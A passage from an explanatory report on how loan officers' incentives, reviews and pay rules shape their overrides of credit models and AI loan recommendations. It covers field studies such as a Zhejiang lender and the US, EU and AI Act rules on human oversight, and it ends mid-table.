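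Loan officers were just as likely to use their discretion when they faced a review, but they used it more generously, proposing ratings about 0.2 notches higher on average. This is equivalent to raising one rating in five by a full notch. One explanation from economic theory is that the loan officer expects the reviewer to mark the rating down, so proposes a higher one, and the reviewer expects this and marks it down. An honest rating would then put the client at a disadvantage, so even honest officers have a reason to exaggerate.

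Credit officers lowered the proposed ratings by 0.12 notches on average. Together, these averages imply that reviewed ratings ended up slightly higher than they would have been without a reviewer. Credit officers reversed about one in six of the notches that loan officers had added through overrides. They did not detectably react to flattering answers to the seven questions, which are harder to spot than overrides.

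More experienced loan officers appear to have learned this. The table shows how many notches higher the ratings were when a loan officer faced a review. It divides officers at the median of 22 previous ratings.

| How the officer raised the rating | Less experienced officers | More experienced officers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the seven questions | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Overrides | 0.16 | 0.07 (not significant) |

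The total was about 0.2 notches for both groups. A bank that monitored only its override rate might conclude that practice had made officers more disciplined, when they had only moved the exaggeration to where nobody corrected it.

The reviews also did not make the ratings better at predicting default. Firms that loan officers upgraded were less likely to default than similar firms, even when the officers knew that someone would check their ratings. The credit officers' corrections had no detectable relationship with default. The corrections mostly cut upgrades, and upgrades mostly went to sounder firms. Credit officers also did not correct habitual exaggerators more heavily than other loan officers. With only 161 defaults, the study could have missed a modest benefit, and it did not measure whether a second signature prevents fraud.

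It is also uncertain whether the reviews caused the exaggeration. Three of the six banks reviewed nearly every rating and two reviewed almost none, so the comparison could reflect other differences between banks. Only one bank had large numbers of both reviewed and unreviewed ratings. At that bank, reviewed ratings were 0.16 notches higher, but the difference fell to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for the officers' experience and gender.

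Second reviewers have worked better in other settings. Brown and colleagues cite Berg (2014), who found that involving risk managers reduced credit risk in mortgage lending, where loan officers have less discretion and probably less soft information. They also cite Mosk (2014), who found that loan officers manipulated information less after a bank took the final decision away from them. The managers who took over had similar goals to the officers, so the two had little reason to haggle. A reviewer may be most useful where the evidence is easy to check or where the reviewer and the officer want the same result.

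A distant reviewer may discount an officer's honest opinion as well as an exaggerated one. Filomeni and colleagues found that firms applying at branches far from the office with final approval received less credit than firms with the same score that applied at nearer branches. The bank used credit scoring throughout, so scoring had not made up for the difficulty of conveying soft information over a distance. This is a serious problem for low-side overrides, since soft information is often the main argument for them.

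### Explaining a decision before its outcome is known

Under process accountability, a reviewer asks what the officer checked, what they learned and why it outweighs the model's recommendation. The reviewer can do this on the day of the decision, before anyone knows how the loan will perform. An officer who reasoned well is also protected if the borrower later defaults through bad luck, as officers under outcome liability often are not.

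The drawback of requiring written reasons is that officers may learn to write good explanations instead of making good decisions. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe pure process accountability as holding people accountable for their efforts with minimal regard for the accuracy or quality of the results.

The claim that accountability makes people less deferential to machines has two main origins. One is a review of psychological experiments by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), which concluded that having to justify oneself encourages open-minded, self-critical thinking only under certain conditions. People must know before they make up their minds that they will have to explain themselves, because those who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments in their own defense. They must also not know what the audience wants to hear, because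 people who know the audience's opinion tend to adopt it. The audience should be well informed and interested in accuracy and in how people reach their judgments.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested accountability on people using an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors from relying on automation, such as missing a problem that the aid did not flag or following a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. Because overall performance and accuracy are closer to results than to reasoning, the experiment supports accountability in general more than it supports process accountability.

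Professionals responded less to accountability. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in similar situations in a simulator and found that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and those pilots may simply be more careful. Loan officers, like pilots, already answer to an employer, so one more demand for an explanation may change little.

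Both simulator studies were about cockpit automation, not credit decisions or modern AI. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, remarks that surprisingly little research examines how the two are related. Applying the results to overrides is therefore mostly inference.

### Designing the demand for reasons

The Swiss banks required officers to give reasons only for overrides, and only after they had decided to override. By Lerner and Tetlock's account, officers asked this late will defend the decision more than reconsider it. The banks also accepted reasons as general as "bank-specific reasons", which give a reviewer nothing to check. And if officers know that the reviewer trusts the model, the easiest way to satisfy the reviewer is to agree with the model, so accountability would make officers defer to it more.

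Asking for reasons only when an officer disagrees with the model also discourages overrides. Under the earlier contract, an officer earns 25 rupees for a repaid loan, loses 100 for a default and gets nothing for declining. After a good interview, the applicant whom the model would reject has an 86% chance of repaying, so approving the loan is worth about 7 rupees to the officer. If writing the reasons is as unpleasant as losing 8 rupees, the officer follows the model and declines, and the lender forgoes a loan worth about $4,300 to it on average. The officer also has no incentive to hold the interview, since no result would change the decision.

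The lender can remove this bias by asking for reasons every time, as the Zhejiang lender does. Approving and declining then take the same 8 rupees of effort, so the effort no longer affects the choice. This adds paperwork, most of it on cases where the officer and the model agree.

A quicker option is to have officers record their own decision before they see the recommendation, so that they can't simply adopt it. In the Colombian trial, committees that did this took about 17 seconds longer per application than committees that saw the score first, a difference that could be due to chance.

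But those committees almost never changed their minds after seeing the score. This did little harm when the score came from a file they had just read. The Zhejiang lender's AI model also uses outside data that the officer may never have seen, so an officer who sticks to a first opinion there could be ignoring evidence. A lender that asks officers to decide before seeing the score should therefore track how often they revise their decisions, and whether those loans perform better than the ones where they kept their decision despite the model's score.

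## Officer incentives when an AI model makes the first recommendation

Loan officers at the lender in Zhejiang see an AI model's recommendation on every application. In July 2024 the lender changed how it evaluates the officers, so Chen and colleagues could compare overrides of the model before and after a change in incentives. None of the studies of volume pay, repayment bonuses or personal liability could make this comparison.

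The lender's officers decided on loans without a model until 2020, and a model made the decisions alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then hired experienced officers from other institutions to make the final decisions. A new 24% cap on interest rates had limited how much more it could charge risky borrowers, and it wanted to reach more small firms, including ones for which soft information was important.

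The new officers had an unusual reason to override the model. The lender had managed without officers for more than two years, so an officer who always agreed with the model might look unnecessary. Chen and colleagues suggest that some officers may revise recommendations mainly to show their value and keep their jobs. Fear of blame makes officers less likely to revise them.

### Whether the officers beat the model

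The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The average loan earned 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the model's recommendations. As a share of the amount lent, the officers' decisions earned 0.2% more on average. In slides from May 2026, Chen and colleagues report that officers added value on 57% of the loans.

An earlier version of the paper, from December 2025, reached the opposite conclusion. It found that officers earned less than the model would have, by about 0.5% of the loan's value, with a median difference near zero and a long tail of losses. The result reversed because the researchers changed the interest rate they assumed for loans the model had recommended rejecting. Those loans made up 61% of the sample.

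A lender that rejects an applicant earns nothing from that applicant, but it still has the money. The 2026 version assumes that the lender would have lent the amount in the model's report to someone else, at the previous month's average rate. Suppose the model recommends rejection but lists an amount of 40,000 yuan at 18%. The officer lends 100,000 yuan at 14.5% for a year, the borrower repays, and the lender pays 2% for its own funds. The loan earns 12,500 yuan. The value of the override depends on what the lender would otherwise have done with the money:

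| Alternative use of the money | Profit from the alternative | Override quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +12,500 |
| 40,000 to another borrower at 14.5% (the 2026 assumption) | 5,000 | +7,500 |
| 40,000 to the same borrower at 18% | 6,400 | +6,100 |
| 100,000 to another borrower at 14.5% | 12,500 | 0 |

The 2026 study's assumption is an awkward compromise, because a lender would lend out the whole 100,000 yuan if it had plenty of other good applicants and none of it otherwise. The Zhejiang lender brought officers back partly to find more clients, which suggests it was short of acceptable borrowers rather than money. If so, the study understates what the officers earned for the lender by approving applicants the model would have rejected.

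The estimate also depends on how much the borrower would have drawn under the model's limit, because the lender grants lines of credit and borrowers choose how much to use. In an example from the paper's appendix, the model recommended a line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%, and the borrower drew 100,000. Chen and colleagues assume that the borrower would have drawn only 50,000 from the smaller line, so the lender earned 5,933 yuan instead of 3,491 and the override was worth 2.4% of the loan. If the borrower would have drawn the full 100,000 from the smaller line, the lender would have earned about 6,982 yuan without the override, which therefore cost it about 1% of the loan.

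The researchers defend their assumption by showing that borrowers with larger credit lines draw almost proportionally more. This evidence only partly supports the assumption, because officers may give larger lines to the borrowers who plan to use them.

Part of the long tail of losses comes from how the study measures override quality. It divides the gain or loss by the amount the officer lent, so a gain can't exceed the profit rate on the officer's own loan, but a loss has no limit. If the officer lends 100,000 yuan at 14% when the model recommended 200,000 at 16%, the lender earns 12,000 instead of an estimated 28,000, which counts as a loss of 16%. The officer may have had a good reason to lend less, but the study assumes the larger loan would have been just as likely to default.

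Very few borrowers in the sample failed to repay their principal. China does not allow personal bankruptcy, and the lender's collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates. Lending more was therefore nearly always more profitable, and the difference in loan amount alone accounts for more than a third of the variation in measured override quality. The profit formula leaves out the cost of collection and the officers' pay.

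### Which overrides did better and worse

Comparisons between loans are more reliable than the overall average, because an error that affects every estimate equally cancels out. The next table shows how much override quality differed between loans with a given feature and other loans, after adjusting for the month, the borrower's industry and the officer. Overrides here include changes to the amount, rate and term.

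| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in yuan per 100,000 lent |
|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +366 |
| Comment discusses business prospects | 14% | +215 |
| Comment mentions family support | 13% | +460 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +440 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +219 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −998 |
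| Customer officer works in a remote area | 13% | −596 |
| Officer is lagging behind colleagues | 41% | −700 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1,465 |
| Officer asked for documents the model had processed | 18% | −481 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | 26% | −233 |
| Officer approved the loan around a holiday | 5% | −385 |

The first five features are signs of soft information. Research assistants sorted 2,000 of the officers' comments by topic, and the researchers used the sorted comments to train a language model to sort the rest. Overrides were more valuable when officers had recorded soft information, as one would expect if the interviews gave them information that the model that made the recommendations did not have.

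However, the measure favors larger loans. If an officer hears an encouraging story and doubles the amount, the override usually looks profitable even if the story was worthless, because nearly everyone repays the principal. Chen and colleagues also ran a test in which borrowers draw the same amount whichever limit applies, up to the model's limit. In that test, only explanations of credit problems and, more weakly, referrals were still associated with better overrides.

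The loss on borrowers from the officer's home province could reflect favoritism, such as an unjustified discount on the interest rate. But these borrowers may differ from the officer's other borrowers in other ways. The lender assigns applications to officers at random, so the researchers could have compared borrowers from the same province who did and did not get an officer from there. Their published tests do not adjust for province. The effect also disappeared when they instead related each loan's actual profit to its estimated profit under the model.

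The loss among officers who were lagging behind colleagues appeared in every test. The researchers counted officers as lagging if they had approved fewer loans that day than the median officer had by the same time in the previous week. The number of approved loans is a key target, and a large screen in the lender's meeting room shows each officer's progress in real time. The loss fits the earlier evidence that volume targets lower standards.

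Pressure may not explain the whole effect, though. If a difficult interview overruns, the officer is further behind when they approve that loan, so difficult loans are more likely to fall in the lagging group. The study also doesn't show what lagging officers did differently. They might have skipped questions, offered a low rate to close the deal quickly, or settled for a small loan that counts as much toward the target as a large one.

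In remote areas, loan officers have more trouble supervising the customer officers who prepare the applications. The loss there also remained in every test, but the remote areas are four whole provinces, whose economies may differ from those elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues interpret the losses on borrowers with other loans as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a model even when it performs better. They argue that officers should defer to the model in complicated cases because it handles them better. One officer told them that ten years of experience gave officers better judgment than the model. But an officer who lends less to an indebted borrower may simply be cautious, and the study counts that caution as a loss.

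The researchers also treat requests for documents the model has already processed as a sign of algorithm aversion. But such a request could equally be a sensible check, because customer officers supply some of the model's inputs and may misrepresent them.

The December version also linked worse overrides to favors for sales staff and to approvals late on Fridays. The revision drops both measures and adds the one for remote areas. It also drops the Shapley shares, which estimated how much of the explained variation was due to soft information, agency problems and behavioral biases. The December version gave different figures for these shares in its introduction and its results. All twelve features in the revision, together with the adjustments for month, industry and officer, explain only about 3% of the variation in override quality, so they would be a poor guide to whether any particular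 override was sound.

### Adding the default rate to the evaluation

Before July 2024, the Zhejiang lender paid each officer a negotiated salary and a bonus and had no formal evaluation policy. Officers knew that loan quality mattered, but nothing explicitly tied their evaluation to it. Since July 1, 2024, the lender has given equal weight in its evaluations to the number of loans an officer approves and the default rate on loans the officer approved in the previous 12 months.

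The effect of this policy on an officer's cut-off depends on the officer's record. Suppose an applicant has a 15% chance of default. If 5% of an officer's recent loans have defaulted, approving this applicant will raise the officer's default rate on average, so the officer has to weigh the higher rate against the extra loan. If 25% of a colleague's loans have defaulted, the same approval will add to the colleague's loan count and, on average, lower their default rate. The policy therefore gives the officer with the worse record more reason to lend, although the lender's break-even point is the same for both.

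The definition of default also affects officers' incentives. The lender counts a loan as in default once a payment is more than 10 days late, and about 16% of the loans in the sample met that definition. If officers' evaluations use the same definition, officers lose credit for loans to borrowers who pay late but may still be profitable. The British lender whose bonus counted only early defaults had a similar problem.

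Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for each half of 2024. The results are again in yuan per 100,000 lent:

| Feature of the loan | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Long comment | +263 | +479 |
| Business prospects | +22 | +466 |
| Family support | +204 | +787 |
| Explained lawsuit or cash flow | +404 | +483 |
| Referral | +267 | +154 |
| Same province | −1,569 | −306 |
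| Remote area | −884 | −203 |
| Lagging behind colleagues | −597 | −937 |
| Loans from other lenders | −1,324 | −1,718 |
| Request for processed documents | −353 | −737 |
| Peak hour | −1 | −603 |
| Around a holiday | −221 | −846 |

Soft information about business prospects and family support was associated with better overrides in the second half than in the first. The losses linked to a shared province and to remote areas shrank so much that they were no longer statistically significant. A lender would hope for these changes from a penalty for default.

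The losses among lagging officers did not shrink, probably because the number of loans still counted for half of the evaluation. An officer who reviewed each file more carefully might also have fallen further behind.

The increase in losses among lagging officers is less certain. The paper reports a p-value of 0.038 for it, meaning that a change this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if nothing had changed. A rough calculation from the published estimates, treating the two halves as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.18. The changes for shared provinces, remote areas and peak hours are much clearer.

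Chen and colleagues conclude that the policy made algorithm aversion and fatigue worse. More careful work could plausibly tire officers, and the peak-hour result supports this. The evidence for greater aversion is weaker. An officer whose evaluation depends on defaults has a new reason to lend less to a borrower who already owes money elsewhere. Chen and colleagues would record the smaller loan as a loss and attribute it to aversion, even if the officer had studied the model's report closely and was only responding to the new policy.

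The comparison has no control group because the policy applied to all the officers at once. By the second half of the year, the officers also had six more months of experience with the model. At about the same time, the lender separated its loan department from the department that solicits applications, whose key measure is the number of approved loans. The same executive had previously managed both. The separation could have reduced favoritism and improved the checks on customer officers even if the officers' evaluation had not changed.

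The samples for the two halves may also differ. The first half contributed 11,375 loans and the second 7,115, probably in part because the researchers dropped loans with borrowing that was not yet due. The remaining loans from late 2024 may include unusually many borrowers who drew money only briefly.

Rejected applications are missing from both halves. If officers responded to the policy by turning down the riskiest borrowers from their home province, the average loss on the remaining ones would shrink. That would be an improvement, but a lender would want to know whether it came from rejecting risky borrowers or from giving the same borrowers better terms.

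The researchers don't report whether average override quality, the override rate or the default rate changed after July. The results therefore show which kinds of overrides improved or worsened relative to others, but not whether the policy made the lender better off. A lender could find out by introducing such a policy for a randomly chosen group of officers first, though it would need many more than 24 officers to detect a modest effect.

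### Overrides that win customers

Costello, Down and Mehta's *Machine + Man* (2019), the manuscript of their 2020 article, reports an earlier randomized experiment on overrides. The experiment involved 428 companies that sell goods on credit and so lend to their customers. The companies used Credit2B, a service whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. In November 2018 the researchers gave about half the companies a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit.

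The experiment varied discretion but not pay, and the researchers could not observe the decision-makers' incentives. Companies without the slider could still depart from the recommendation, subject to their internal controls.

The slider increased overrides, with deviations from the recommended limit growing by 18% more among companies that had it than among those that did not. Companies with the slider raised some limits and cut others without lending more overall. Their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the control group's customers, but the gain came only from customers that were private firms with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For other customers, the additional discretion did not detectably improve the assessment of risk, probably because the model already had enough information.

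When several suppliers were competing for a customer, however, companies with the slider took on more credit risk but also received more orders from that customer later. A supplier can afford more defaults than a bank because it also earns a margin on the goods. For example, a supplier that buys goods for $7,000 and sells them for $10,000 gains $3,000 if the customer pays and loses $7,000 if the customer does not. It breaks even at a 70% chance of payment, whereas the lender in the bakery example needed about 89%. An override that looks bad to a credit manager may therefore be good for the company as a whole.

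The experiment also favored overrides more than simply lifting a restriction would, because companies were told by email and in a webinar to use the slider when they had private information about a customer. The results cover only the first three months, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

Competition can also lead officers to charge too little. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) compared human and machine underwriters of car loans in a randomized experiment that, according to CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences*, spanned 2 million applications in 40 US states. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the machines did better partly because the human underwriters had an incentive to underprice loans to win the bid. The experiment did not measure people's overrides of a recommendation.

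Officers in Zhejiang also charged lower interest rates than the model recommended, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the officers may have been responding to competition from other lenders. Chen and colleagues assume that borrowers whom the model approved would have accepted its higher rate. If the model recommends 16% on a loan of 100,000 yuan, the officer offers 14%, and funds cost 2%, the lender earns 12,000 yuan instead of 14,000. But the discount earns the lender more on average if more than one in seven such borrowers would have refused the loan at 16%. A lender could test this by offering the model's rate to a random group of approved applicants and counting how many accept.

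### Choosing not to see an explanation

Repayment-based pay may also affect what people want to know about a model. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked participants to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender, using an AI model's default predictions. They could also see explanations of those predictions. When an explanation showed that the model penalized borrowers for being non-White or female, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have maximized profit.

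The experiment's registration, Chan (2025), *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, describes a choice between approving two loans and approving one. Some participants received fixed pay, while others' pay depended on whether the loans were repaid. Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, lists the fixed bonus as $0.50 and the repayment bonus as $1.00.

Participants with a repayment bonus sought out the model's predictions but avoided its explanations. Chan interprets this as willful ignorance. If participants learn that a profitable recommendation rests on a borrower's race, they must either follow it knowingly or risk the bonus by overriding it. They can avoid that choice by not reading the explanation. The avoidance faded when Chan described the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details. This supports Chan's interpretation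 because participants then had less to feel uncomfortable about.

People may also read too few explanations because they undervalue them. In a second experiment, participants did so even when an explanation would have complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate. Chan attributes this to a failure to think through how they would act on each possible explanation.

The bakery that closed to install an oven shows what they may have missed. Suppose the model recommends rejection, and the officer knows about the closure but not the model's reason. The reason is equally likely to be the dip in cash flow, which the closure explains, or missed payments, which it does not. The chance of repayment is 95% in the first case and 65% in the second, so without the model's explanation the officer estimates 80%, which is too low to approve the loan. With the explanation, the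 officer can approve the loan in the first case and earn the lender $4,400 on average. Since that case has a 50% chance of occurring, the explanation has an expected value of $2,200.

The participants in these experiments responded to AI recommendations, but they were not bank employees. Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* reports that Chan recruited 2,512 people online. A dollar is also a small incentive, and a professional who handles hundreds of applications might read explanations out of habit or because a manager expects it. The experiment is better evidence that pay tied to loan repayment can discourage people from examining a model's reasons than of how often this happens in banks.

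### When explanations improved overrides

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on loan evaluation that varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about applicants and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale. According to Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, the evaluators made an independent decision before receiving the algorithm's recommendation and a final decision afterwards. The researchers therefore observed overrides of a machine recommendation, but the published descriptions mention no variation in pay.

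People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. The algorithm was already accurate, so most of the improvement came from a small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an interview about this experiment, Lu said that showing the rationale made disagreement more selective and more effective without substantially increasing it. Evaluators did best when they disagreed because the factors the algorithm highlighted seemed to contradict one another, but too much disagreement made decisions worse.

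According to Lu, working with the algorithm reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing approvals of borrowers who later defaulted.

Together with Chan's results, this suggests that basing officers' pay on repayment can conflict with giving them explanations of the model's recommendations. Such pay gives officers a reason to care whether the model is right, but it may also lead some to avoid the explanations that would help them judge. A lender could show the explanation on every application instead of leaving officers to open it. Officers could still skim past it, so the lender might also ask them, before they override the model, to name the factor in the explanation that they think it misjudged.

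## What the law requires of officers' pay and of human review

Some laws limit how a lender may pay the people who arrange or assess loans, and others require that a person be able to reverse an AI model's decision. Most of these laws exist to protect borrowers, so a lender could obey them all and still lose money on its officers' overrides.

### The US rule on mortgage pay

Regulation Z, which implements the US Truth in Lending Act, bans lenders from basing a "loan originator's" pay on the terms of a mortgage. The Federal Reserve introduced the ban in its 2010 notice *Truth in Lending*, with the stated aim of protecting consumers from unfair or abusive practices that can arise from originators' pay. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is now responsible for the rule.

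Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1026.36*, the test is whether the originator's pay would have been different if a term of the loan had been different. A lender can't pay more for a 7% mortgage than for a 6% one, or more for a loan with a prepayment penalty. It also can't base pay on a proxy, which is a factor that consistently varies with the terms and that the originator can influence. For example, a lender that keeps only five-year loans and sells the rest can't pay a higher commission on the loans it keeps, because the originator can steer a borrower toward a five-year loan. A lender can pay a higher commission in a state where interest rates are higher, because the originator can't change the property's location.

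Lenders may still pay originators by volume. The commentary allows a fixed sum per loan, such as $600, a fixed percentage of the amount lent, and a guaranteed bonus for reaching a monthly volume target. Targets of this kind have led to worse loans at the end of the month. Lenders may also base pay on the long-term performance of an originator's loans or on the quality of the loan files. Bonuses that depend on mortgage profits are more tightly limited, usually to 10% of the originator's total pay.

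The rule therefore affects some overrides more than others. Suppose a model recommends a $200,000 mortgage at 6.5%, and the officer earns 1% of the amount lent. Raising the rate to 7% earns the officer nothing extra, but raising the amount to $250,000 earns another $500. If the model had recommended rejection, approving the $200,000 loan would earn the officer $2,000.

The officer also loses no pay by offering a discount, since the lender can't cut it to cover the lower rate. The CHLA, a trade group of mortgage lenders, wants to change this. According to National Mortgage Professional's *CHLA Uses Trump Mortgage Order To Renew Push For LO Comp Reform*, the group's proposal could let an employer use the officer's pay to help fund a discount. Officers would then have a reason to resist unnecessary discounts, but some brokers' advocates warn that removing all the restrictions could revive steering.

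### Loans and employees outside the US rule

The pay restrictions cover only closed-end consumer loans secured by a dwelling, including second mortgages and some reverse mortgages. They do not cover home equity lines of credit, car loans, unsecured personal loans or business loans. The restrictions would not apply to most of the lending in the studies of pay and rotation, even if it had taken place in the United States.

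The rule also leaves out some of the employees who make overrides, because it is aimed at people who could talk a borrower into an expensive loan. An underwriter who evaluates the application and decides whether the borrower qualifies isn't a loan originator, provided that only an originator communicates the decision and any terms to the borrower. An officer who both negotiates with the borrower and decides on the loan is covered.

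The banking agencies' 2010 guidance on incentive pay separately addressed risk to the lender. It covered groups of employees who could together expose a bank to material risk, and gave loan officers as an example. It called for incentives that balance risk and reward but did not prohibit pay based on loan volume.

The mortgage pay rule was still in place in mid-2026, despite an attempt to change it in 2025. In June 2025, Consumer Finance Monitor (2025) reported that the CFPB had sent a filing on the rule to the White House budget office. Bloomberg Tax's *CFPB Post-Crisis Mortgage Loan Pay Rule Eyed for Trump Rollback* described a planned rollback, but no text was public. A presidential order on mortgage credit in March 2026 did not specifically address originators' pay, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Policy Update* (2026). The CFPB then asked for public comments on access to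 mortgages. National Mortgage Professional reported at that stage that nobody had proposed or adopted a change to the pay rule, and Financial Services Perspectives (2026) found the rule listed among the CFPB's long-term actions in July.

### European rules on pay

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, addresses loan quality more directly. Its *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* aim to keep the credit quality of new loans high and to protect consumers. They require banks to include measures of credit quality when setting variable pay for staff who grant credit, and to avoid pay that encourages more risk than the bank is willing to take. The guidelines don't prescribe a formula, so a bank could still count loan volume alongside credit quality.

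The draft guidelines applied these principles to all staff engaged in granting, administering and monitoring credit. In a consultation response published by the EBA, one respondent objected that banks were automating retail lending, with most checks and decisions made by computer or centrally. That objection is reasonable for employees who only pass on a decision, but not for an officer who can override the model, because that officer's pay can still affect which loans the bank makes.

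The EU's 2014 Mortgage Credit Directive requires lenders to take measures against conflicts of interest in the pay of staff who assess whether a borrower can repay. In particular, their pay must not depend on the number or proportion of applications accepted. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive extends this principle to most other consumer loans from November 20, 2026. Both directives take effect through national laws, and lenders may adapt the principles to their size and the complexity of their business.

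American and European law differ most on whether pay may depend on the share of applications that become loans. The US commentary lists that share as a permissible basis for an originator's pay, while the European directives reject it for staff who assess creditworthiness. A lender could comply with both by separating sales from credit assessment and paying only the salespeople for volume. But if the salesperson also interviews the applicant, the assessor may have to rely on information from someone who is paid to get the loan approved.

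### The AI Act's requirements for human oversight

The EU's AI Act has special requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including those intended "to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). This covers a model that assesses a person applying for a mortgage, but not one that only scores companies.

Having a loan officer review a model's decisions doesn't take the model out of the high-risk category. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat human involvement as a requirement for high-risk systems that has no effect on their classification.

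The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page with the amended text of the Act's main provision on oversight, concerns the design of the system. The supplier must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine), interpret the system's output, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case.

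The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the lender's own duties. The lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and financial institutions must keep them with the records that financial law requires. Six months would be too short to judge overrides on one-year loans.

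Neither article mentions the overseer's pay or performance targets. Article 26 also leaves the lender free to organize its own resources to carry out oversight. "Support" might be read to include pay that does not penalize a justified override, but the text does not require that reading. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. An officer's pay and targets are part of that context.

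These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until December 2, 2027 for credit-scoring systems. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterward, so a lender that introduces a model in November 2027 could use it for years without meeting these requirements.

### Human involvement after the SCHUFA ruling

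Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that significantly affect a person, such as the refusal of a loan, when they are based solely on automated processing. A lender may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorizes them or if the person explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can present their own view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

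A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an officer confirm each of the model's decisions. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

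The case concerned a score from an outside bureau, but the same reasoning seems to apply to a lender's own model. Guidelines from European data protection authorities say that human involvement must be more than token. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The ruling gives lenders a new reason to look at their override rate. US bank examiners worry about high rates, but a European court may suspect that a rate near zero means officers aren't really deciding. A low rate alone doesn't prove this, since officers who read every file carefully might still agree with a good model. A lender would need other evidence of real review, such as the time officers spend on each file and their stated reasons for agreeing with the model.

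The new Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers more specific rights when a lender assesses their creditworthiness using automated processing of personal data. They can request an explanation, give their own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The directive will often also restrict the pay of the officer who carries out that review.

### What US supervisors expect lenders to record

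From 2011, US supervisory guidance on models told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and to track and analyze how the overrides performed. It treated a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model's results, as a sign that the model might need revision.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced that text on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the guidance covers AI models other than generative and agentic AI. It therefore covers a conventional machine-learning model that predicts default, but not an AI agent that reads loan files and writes recommendations.

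Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. Its list of withdrawn documents does not include the FDIC's manual chapter on scoring, so banks, especially smaller ones, may find more about overrides in that older chapter than in the guidance on model risk.

Fair-lending law separately requires lenders to keep records. Under Regulation B, a lender must generally keep a consumer's application, and any recorded information used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of its decision. That information would include an officer's written reason for an override. The regulation does not require the lender to calculate whether the override made money.

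### Whether any rule covers the reviewer's incentives

Within EU law, the capital rules come closest to requiring banks to judge officers by their overrides. Some banks use their own ratings to calculate how much capital they need. Article 172 of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires these banks to record who is responsible when human judgment overrides a rating. They must also analyze how the overridden loans performed, including separately for each responsible person, which would show whether one officer's overrides did better than another's. However, the rule covers ratings rather than decisions to lend, and it doesn't require banks to use the results to set pay.

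The AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR do not regulate reviewers' pay. The Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers a right to human review and, in a separate article, restricts how lenders pay staff who assess creditworthiness. The restriction covers an officer who reassesses creditworthiness during a review, but it does not require the lender to reward accurate reviews or to protect the officer from blame for a justified override.

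The EU's data protection supervisor argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that reviewers can act independently only if they do not fear consequences for overriding the system. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation. Its example is Robodebt, an Australian program that automatically identified supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Employees were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued rather than their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review.

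In Robodebt, which did not involve lending, targets pushed employees to accept the machine's output. Paying loan officers by volume has the opposite effect when they review an AI denial, because they earn money by reversing it.

### Volume pay and an AI denial

Suppose an AI model recommends denying a loan, and an officer who earns $600 for every loan made can override it. The officer deals with the applicant and also assesses whether they can repay. The legal position depends on the borrower and the type of loan:

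| Loan | Paying the officer $600 per loan | Human review of the denial |
|---|---|---|
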